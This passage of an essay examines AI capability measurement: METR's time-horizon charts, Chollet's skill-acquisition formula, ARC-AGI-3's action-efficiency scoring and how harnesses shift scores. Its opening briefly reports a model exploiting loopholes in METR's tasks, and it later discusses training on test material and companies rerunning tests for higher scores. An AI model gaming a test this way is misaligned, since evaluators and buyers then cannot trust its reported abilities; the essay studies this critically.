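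METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. For a buyer, the standard rule is still the most useful, because a model that exploits a loophole hasn't done the task. A regulator who wants to know the most the model could do would need a new test without the loopholes.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

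### Scores and results in use

Measuring the results when people use the models at work is a better check on usefulness, but those results depend on the organisation as well as the model. A company may have too few people to review what a model writes, or may give it only easy jobs.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of this question inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research, but considered that share very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

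METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose AI does half the work on a project 12 times as fast and has no effect on the other half. The whole project then goes only 1.85 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

The example shows only that an organisation can make a very large gain on some tasks and a much smaller gain overall. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's work divides as it does in the example.

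The study is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. It reports no outcome independent of benchmarks, since the 1.9 is the speed at which benchmark results improved. METR warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests tend to leave out.

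The comparison is informative, but it isn't an experiment, because employees decide which work to give a model. They may give it harder work as it improves, so its success rate could stay flat even as its ability rises. The data are therefore weaker evidence of how fast models are improving than of a difference between an hour on METR's chart and an hour of office work.

Some of METR's own results point the same way and are easier to attribute to the models. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer, and that they also did worse on messier tasks. METR set the tasks and ran the agents itself, so an employer's habits can't explain either result.

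Measuring how much time AI saves has become difficult too. METR (2026) reports that many software developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer supervises three agents for three hours and each agent finishes one task, it is unclear whether each task took one hour or three. To isolate a model's effect, researchers would need to change only the model and keep the team and the work the same.

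### Is an hour a unit of ability?

A more basic objection is that these scores have no meaningful unit. A rise from 30% to 50% on a benchmark may reflect a large advance in ability, or it may reflect a small one if the benchmark includes many tasks of about the same difficulty. The number of hours people need for a task has a meaning outside the test, but tasks can take a long time for very different reasons. Copying out a dictionary by hand might take as long as proving a difficult theorem, but we would not conclude that the two require equal ability.

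METR's definition of a task deals with part of this objection. A task has to be a coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, however long they take altogether. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task if each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

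Defenders can also point out that a useful unit does not have to capture what makes tasks difficult. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), human time puts very different tasks on a common scale, and the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real. This argument is reasonable if human time predicts which tasks models can complete, and we can check whether it does.

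Nguyen and Fithian did so with data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were little harder for models than two-minute ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old method did, by all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

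They then compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of α, which measures ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the two were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to how models compare with one another, even where the conversion into hours is wrong. (Epoch's combined index also does without hours, which lets it cover many benchmarks but makes its scale harder to interpret.)

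The individual time horizons are less dependable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

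These results support hours as a rough unit of difficulty for software tasks, but not for tasks in general. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time people took was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically relevant work. Even within software, the longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship between time and difficulty holds for longer tasks. If it flattens again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a model could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon with only a small improvement in ability.

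## Can a test measure how fast a system learns instead of what it can do?

A time horizon, like an ordinary benchmark score, measures what a system can do when it is tested. Two systems can get the same score even if one needed an afternoon of practice and the other the equivalent of thousands of years. Several researchers think this difference matters more than the score and want tests to measure how efficiently a system learns.

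### Buying skill

A machine's skill can come from what its programmers wrote into it or from enormous amounts of practice. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill at a task without making the system better at anything else. If an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and writes a program that outputs the solution, the program gets the right answer, but only the engineer used intelligence to find it.

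His extreme example of gaining skill from data is a table that lists situations and what to do in each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its response. With enough entries, it could master any video game, because developers can record as much play as they need. But the extra entries would not help in a situation unlike any in the table.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. A strong human player can often do well with a new character on the first try.

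Chollet's argument shows that skill does not prove an ability to learn, but it does not show that systems trained on a lot of data lack that ability. In 2019 he considered deep-learning systems conceptually similar to the table. That description is too harsh for current reasoning models. Even the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, credits them with some ability to adapt.

### Chollet's formula

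Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it is given. His formula is an average over tasks:

I = average over tasks T of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)], with the sum taken over curricula C

- The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
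- A *curriculum*, C, is one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.
- *Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it practises.
- *Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a share of the solution.
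- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the share of the solution that is still missing if we have both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice.

Chollet measures these shares with Kolmogorov complexity. Let H(Sol) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(Sol | x) the length of the shortest program that produces that solution with x as a free input. Then:

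P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | system at start)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | system at step t) − H(Sol | system at step t, data at step t)] / H(Sol), summed over steps t

GD = H(Sol | best practice program, system at start) / H(Sol)

One of Chollet's examples illustrates generalisation difficulty. A system practises on −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". It is then tested on −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". A short rule that fits the practice data, "true if the number is above zero", gets this wrong. A longer program that stores both practice numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The short rule discarded information that wasn't needed to fit the practice data but was needed for the test.

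Suppose that three systems learn the same task, that its shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and that ω · θ is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each system has only one possible curriculum:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| System with more built in | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

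The quick learner starts with 200 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 800 from practice. The slow learner must see much of the same information several times, and that information counts as new experience each time until the system absorbs it. The third system needs the least practice but scores lowest, because its developers built in most of the solution beforehand and left little for it to generalise. If they had built in the whole solution, its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be zero.

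### Which terms can anyone calculate?

Like universal intelligence, P, E and GD depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. For a large language model, we can't even approximate them well. We don't know the shortest program that can maintain a company's software, or how much of that program the model's training data already contained. To calculate E, we would also need to know which parts of each example were new to the model.

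In Chollet's setup, everything a system contains before it practises a task counts as a prior. For a language model taking a new test, that includes what it learned from its original training text. Testers can choose the scope, θ, and ω, and can observe whether the model reaches θ. They can also count the examples or attempts it uses, which is a rough substitute for E.

Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors. This is sensible, but it rules out the comparison many people care about most, between a person and a model trained on much of the internet.

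### Intelligence as a rate of change

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, a calculator that always has the information and time it needs is not intelligent, even if it does difficult calculations.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's problem-solving score at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that score changes, S′(t). An ordinary program always has the same score, so its rate is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. The systems Wang wants to build would keep adapting at a roughly constant rate. He calls S(t) skill and thinks S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

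The original intelligence quotient was also a kind of rate, because it divided a child's mental age by their actual age. People start life with fairly similar abilities, so even a single test is a rough guide to how fast someone has learned.

Wang therefore recommends dynamic tests, which Legg and Hutter also considered. But benchmark scores are not a very good scale for measuring the rate of learning. Suppose one system improves from 20% to 40% in a week and another from 80% to 90%. The first gained more points, but the second may have learned more if the questions it newly answered are much harder. A system that starts at 100% cannot raise its score. Prior knowledge also affects the rate, just as someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English.

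Wang accepts that any choice of problems introduces bias, and he does not expect one test to determine how intelligent a system is. He also considers Chollet's visual puzzles too specific to suit NARS, the reasoning system he develops.

### Should success count for more?

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge is a mark of intelligence, but they think his definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. They compare it to a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something remarkable but copes badly when help runs out, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothes. They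 consider most of us Fragile Geniuses because we would struggle without other people's knowledge and technology.

They suggest that the definition should give more weight to how difficult a system's tasks are and how well it does them. This would avoid some odd results, such as concluding that a surgeon has lost her intelligence because she has mastered every operation in her field and stopped improving.

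The bee is a weaker example, because its skill at navigation could be mostly inherited. If so, evolution supplied the priors, and Chollet's measure would give the bee little credit. Crosby and Shevlin have a good case for reporting success as well as learning, but success alone would not distinguish a bee that had learned to navigate from one born with the ability.

Wang himself includes success in his definition of intelligence. *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines it as a system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

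### Fast adaptation without generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want to measure learning, but they reject general intelligence as a goal. They propose a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

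Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence only seems general because we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

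They argue that if resources are limited, specialized systems should outperform general ones. An AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures than one that does nothing else. They acknowledge that learning related tasks together can improve performance, but it can also reduce it if the tasks compete for the same parts of a network.

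Their proposal resembles Chollet's, except that they object to calling human-like ability "general" and to using people as the standard. But a system that could learn to exceed people at any human task would still need enormous breadth, so their proposal in effect still requires generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues also do not specify whether their metric should measure learning speed in hours, examples or computation, or what makes a task useful. More seriously, they give no formula that corrects for prior knowledge, so a system that had secretly practised a task for years would appear to learn it almost instantly. They criticise performance measures for needing an ever-growing list of tasks, but testers would also have to choose tasks on which to measure speed.

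### Holding priors and experience fixed

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, instead of trying to calculate his formula for real systems. The test was meant to give everyone the same priors and the same experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

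To limit the effect of priors, Chollet used only concepts that psychologists believe people are born with or acquire as small children. These include object persistence, counting small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. To limit experience, he supplied few examples, wrote the puzzles by hand and kept some private. If a program had generated them, developers could have figured out how it worked and produced unlimited practice material.

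Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how hard it was to generalise to the puzzles, and that nobody had shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He also noted that some puzzles might overlap and that psychologists had not settled which knowledge is innate.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version without training.

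Developers could still raise a system's score by building in their own knowledge or adding practice data. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Its developers made heavy use of artificially generated practice data, which the first version of the test was designed to prevent.

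Another entry, CompressARC, comes much closer to the kind of learning Chollet wanted to measure. It is a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, which start at random. It trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes and then gives its answer. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its experience is known exactly because it trains on no other data, and its priors are whatever its designers built into the network and the training method. We can't specify a large language model's experience and priors this way, so we can compare its scores with CompressARC's but not its efficiency.

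### Signs of earlier practice

The Foundation's main evidence that commercial models had seen similar puzzles is the Gemini 3 test described earlier. The prompt did not explain which colors the numbers stood for, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that models are overfitting to both versions of the test, whether by accident or on purpose, but cannot measure how much this helps. The evidence is good enough to show that the model had been exposed to ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence that the model had been trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could learn the colour code from text about them.

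A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on similar puzzles beforehand. The test fixes how many examples a solver sees during the test, but it doesn't limit how many the solver has seen before.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

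This is close to an improvement Chollet suggested in 2019. The solver of a puzzle could ask for new examples and get feedback on each answer until it was reliably right, and the test would then score it by how much feedback it needed.

The Foundation tries to make practice less useful by making the games different from one another. It considers two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needed its own 100-line program, one 100-line program that solved both would suggest that the games were too similar. The 110 private games are also deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

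The human results come from 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received a fee for taking part and $5 for each game they solved. The Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this required only two out of ten players to solve each game, so it does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

### How the score works

The test measures *action efficiency*, which is how few actions a system needs to complete a new game, compared with people. For each level, the Foundation sets the human baseline at the upper median number of actions, counting only the people who completed the level. If four or five of the ten people complete it, the baseline is therefore the third-best result out of ten, which is better than a typical person would do.

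If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a, its score for the level is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Squaring makes inefficiency more costly. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one very efficient level from dominating the result. (The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the limit as well, which gives about 132%.)

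Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score for the game is the weighted average of the level scores or the weighted share of levels completed, whichever is smaller. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose each level has a baseline of 10 actions. A system takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth:

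| Level | Weight | Actions | h/a | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 5 | Failed | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4 |

The weighted average is 4/15, or about 27%, even though the system completed 80% of the levels. Weighting the levels reduces the score from 80% to 67% (10/15). Counting efficiency without squaring it would reduce the score further to 37%, and squaring it brings the score down to 27%.

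A system that completed all five levels in 20 actions each would score slightly less, 25%. One that matched the baseline on three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. The total therefore doesn't show whether a system is slow or unable to finish, but the scores for individual levels would.

### The first results

When the test came out in March 2026, four leading models attempted 55 of the private games:

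| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.10% |

These scores are very low, but they do not mean that the models could do almost nothing. If every game had five levels, a system could score 0.50% by completing the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline. It could also match the baseline on the first level of one game in 13 and fail everything else. Either way, the models were far behind people who were seeing the games for the first time. (Later scores are much higher.)

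### What action efficiency leaves out

Action efficiency counts the actions used to learn a level together with those needed to complete it. Suppose someone who already knows a level can complete it in 8 actions. If a new player takes 10 and a system takes 20, the player used 2 actions to learn what to do and the system used 12. The system scores 25%, although it needed six times as many actions to learn. The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions that each game requires, so it could report the number of actions used for learning separately.

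The score does not count computation either. A system can reason for any length of time between moves without using up actions. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many. In a game, two systems could differ by a similar amount in how much they reason, yet make the same moves and get the same score.

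Leaving out computation is partly justified. A player who imagines the result of a move before making it has learned something about the game, and the test is supposed to reward that. The Foundation also publishes the cost of each run next to the score, but that doesn't include the cost of training the model.

The largest gap between the ARC-AGI-3 score and Chollet's formula is that the score doesn't account for prior training. The formula counts both prior knowledge (P) and experience (E) against a system. The number of actions roughly measures E, but nothing in the score corresponds to P. A model that learned from general text could get the same score as one that practised on a million similar games, although Chollet would consider the first more intelligent.

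The Foundation recognises this risk and says that its official results will focus on systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, and that it will discount gains from targeted training as far as possible. But it reaches commercial models through an online service and cannot see how their developers trained them. A low score is therefore better evidence about learning than a high one. A system that scores low could not learn the games efficiently even with all its training, whereas a high score may depend heavily on practice that nobody has counted.

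ARC-AGI-3 also relies on goals that people chose. The player has to discover the goal, but the designer fixed it in advance, and moving to a new level confirms that the player has reached it, much like a reward. An agent that understood a game perfectly but used the game to make patterns instead of pursuing the goal would score zero.

Chollet suggested another test that would deal more directly with prior training. Developers would train a system on one game, and independent testers would then give it several related games that the developers had never seen. A system that had learned Dota 2, for example, might have to learn League of Legends. Its score would depend on how much practice it needed to reach a set level and how different the new game was. Testers could do this fairly with systems that start from scratch, but they would first have to find out how much a large language model already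 knew about the new game.

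## How much of a score belongs to the software around the model?

A language model takes in text or pictures and produces text, so to play a game it needs another program to show it the screen, find the chosen move in its reply, press the button and show it what happened. This program, called the *harness*, also determines what the model can remember from one move to the next and whether it can run code or use other tools. On ARC-AGI-3, which scores players by how few actions they need to complete unfamiliar games, changing the harness has raised one model's score by as much as 80 percentage points.

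### What a harness can supply

In ARC-AGI-3, a harness can show the model each screen as an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of what has changed since the last move, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). The choice of format affects how much the model has to work out for itself. A list of changes shows the model what its last move did, while without one it would have to compare two grids of 4,096 squares each.

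Other aids do more of the work, and some of them are useful only for one test:

| Aid | Example | Would it help with other tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A record of earlier moves and the reasons for them | Yes, with almost any long task |
| Tools | The ability to write and run programs | Yes, with many |
| Map | A plan of the rooms explored so far | Only where there is a space to explore |
| Strategy | Advice to simulate the game before acting | With other games and some scientific problems |
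| Solution | A recording of the winning moves | No |

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* warns that aids built for a specific task or domain can make scores misleading. In *task-specific overfitting*, someone who knows the games prepares a system for them and then tests it on the same games. In *domain-specific overfitting*, the designer prepares the system for games of this type, for example by writing strategies for them into the harness. Either can raise the score without making the system better at anything else.

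The Foundation therefore began with what it called "no harness". It gave the models no tools and used the same short prompt to tell each one that it was playing a game and should try to win. Strictly speaking, this was still a harness, because a program had to pass messages between the model and the game and select which old messages to keep.

### A harness built on three games

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python programs to search its record of past moves, so it did not have to keep every screen in view.

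In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concludes that the model could read the grids well enough to play, and that performance with a harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

The first conclusion is sound for TR87, but the second is less secure. TR87 is not one of the three games on which the researchers built their harnesses. If the researchers had not seen it in some other form, the rise to 97.1% is an example of a harness helping with a new game. Running programs over a record of past moves is also a fairly general technique. The two results show that a harness can raise the score greatly in one game and not at all in another, so a good result on a few games does not reliably predict results on the rest.

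### General tools and a written strategy

Later experiments help separate the effect of general tools from that of strategies. *Schema* (2026) compares three kinds of harness on the 25 public games. The first is the basic harness, without tools. The second is an ordinary programming assistant, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which lets the model keep notes and run code. The third, Schema, has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against what it observes, and use it to plan.

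With the basic harness, four combinations of model and settings each won between zero and six of the 25 games. With the programming assistants, Claude Fable 5 won 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 15. With Schema, both won all 25. General tools were therefore enough to win more than half of the games, and Schema's added strategy accounted for the rest.

The planning component can save many actions. On one level, the full system took 65 actions, while the model took 233 without the component. Even without it, the model apparently understood the rules, because its program had passed all 252 checks against the game's behaviour by the start of the level, but it worked out its routes by hand. If 65 were the human baseline, a player who took 233 actions would score about 8% on the level.

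*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar strategy. The model has to reduce each screen to the few facts that matter, write a program that predicts the next screen, correct the program whenever a prediction fails, and search for a winning sequence once it trusts the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the Foundation's own test. (The two tests had different budgets, so the gain is only indicative.)

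The credit for this result is hard to divide between the model and its instructions. The instructions contain no facts about any particular game, and the model wrote the programs itself, about 4,400 lines across 22 games. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a system will come up with the idea of modelling an unfamiliar game, and the instructions supplied that idea.

The software company Agno reports a much clearer case of outside help. A small Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 37.33 on the public games starting from nothing and 96.42 with notes GPT-5.6 had written about the games. These are a vendor's own figures, but the result is easy to believe because most of the work of learning a game is finding out its rules, which GPT-5.6 had already done.

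### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the private games used to test commercial models. OpenAI objected that the official harness was withholding something its models normally have, which intensified the dispute over harnesses. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to memory.

Sol reasons privately before each reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per square, that limit holds about 42 screens, while a game can take people hundreds of moves.

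OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Both are standard features of its products. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

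A threefold rise in score does not necessarily mean that a system can do three times as much. The test squares efficiency, so a player who completed the same levels with about 41% fewer actions would get nearly the same rise. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome and used the public games, which ARC Prize does not count. ARC Prize originally called these games easier than the private ones but now describes them as harder. Still, neither setting contained any information about the games, so the result is good evidence that the official harness had been lowering the model's score.

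### GPT-6 Astra with and without its usual memory

In September 2026, the Foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions. The *Standard harness* gives all companies' models the same simple interface and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which in Astra's case are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

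| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but it mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

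The adapter also had an advantage with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5 points probably came from better handling of the long record of play. Small differences within the adapter column mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

The adapter was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every level of effort. At maximum effort, it cost $17,332, compared with $26,098. Giving the model less memory did not save work, because the model had to keep repeating reasoning it had already done.

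The 99.9% score attracted the most attention and often appeared next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparable scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's moves with those of its human testers. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

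The Foundation does not consider this proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026 and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, listed results can come from either harness, so comparing these scores with Astra's 62.7% requires knowing which harness produced them.

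Every other ARC-AGI-3 score listed from 7 October to 20 November was below 6%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the original puzzles but 2.55% on the games. This gap fits the Foundation's remark that models either understand a game or do not, although different harnesses could have widened it.

### Pokémon

The Pokémon games, another popular test of language models, raise the same question over a much longer period of play. A player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and wins a series of battles. The harness can give the model only a picture of the screen and a set of buttons, or add a map and separate helpers for battles and navigation.

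Anthropic's Claude was deliberately given few aids in its early runs. It misread the screen, lost track of where it had been and got stuck in loops. Some people who followed the runs thought fairly simple software could fix these problems by giving Claude a map and starting a fresh conversation for each kind of decision. Others replied that people would then be supplying the abilities Claude lacked. Both could be right, because the first claim is about what Claude could do with help and the second is about what it could do alone.

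OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness, playing from pictures of the screen. That rules out some of the help a harness can give, such as reading the player's exact position from the game's memory. But guides to *FireRed* have been online for about two decades, and Sol may have learned a good deal about the game from them, including maps that the harness did not supply.

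Karten's *Continual Harness* describes another approach, in which the model builds its own aids. In tests on *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*, the system started with no memories, hand-made tools or software specific to the game. As it played, the model saved memories, wrote reusable skills, created helpers and revised its own prompt. It completed goals in the early and middle parts of the games.

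A map that a model draws itself is evidence of the model's ability in a way that a ready-made one is not. People still deserve some credit, because they built the software that lets the model save the map and prompts it to improve its methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to ARC-AGI-3. In some runs, the agents could improve only their memory, and in others they could also change their skills and tools. The experiments showed clear benefits, which suggests that models can now provide some of the help people used to write into a harness.

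Astra provides more direct evidence. In one of the Foundation's tests, it could run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and predicting the guards' movements. This is close to the strategy in NVIDIA's instructions.

### Which help should count?

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation argues that a truly general system would not need task-specific help. Its human testers complete games without a briefing, so a machine that needs special preparation has not matched them. The Foundation also expects useful general ideas to move from harnesses into models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it.

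OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, so tests should use the settings people use in practice. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and removing that reasoning after every move tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Retained reasoning helps with almost any long task and gives the model no information about the games, so the Foundation's complaint about special preparation does not apply to it. According to the technology site Noqta, Chollet makes roughly the same distinction and would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer.

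Two good reasons remain for keeping the Standard harness. One is that companies could otherwise choose whichever conditions suit them best. The table of Astra's results has 12 scores between 17.5% and 99.9%, and a company would naturally advertise the highest. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves.

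The other reason is that outsiders cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves, whereas researchers can read the notes in the Standard harness and see which conclusions the model recorded. Publishing both scores, as the Foundation now does, is better than choosing between them. The choice of software also affects METR's time horizons, which measure a model together with the software that runs it.

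### Intelligence as a property of an agent in a context

Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to look for the model's own score. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other people, and never to the agent alone.

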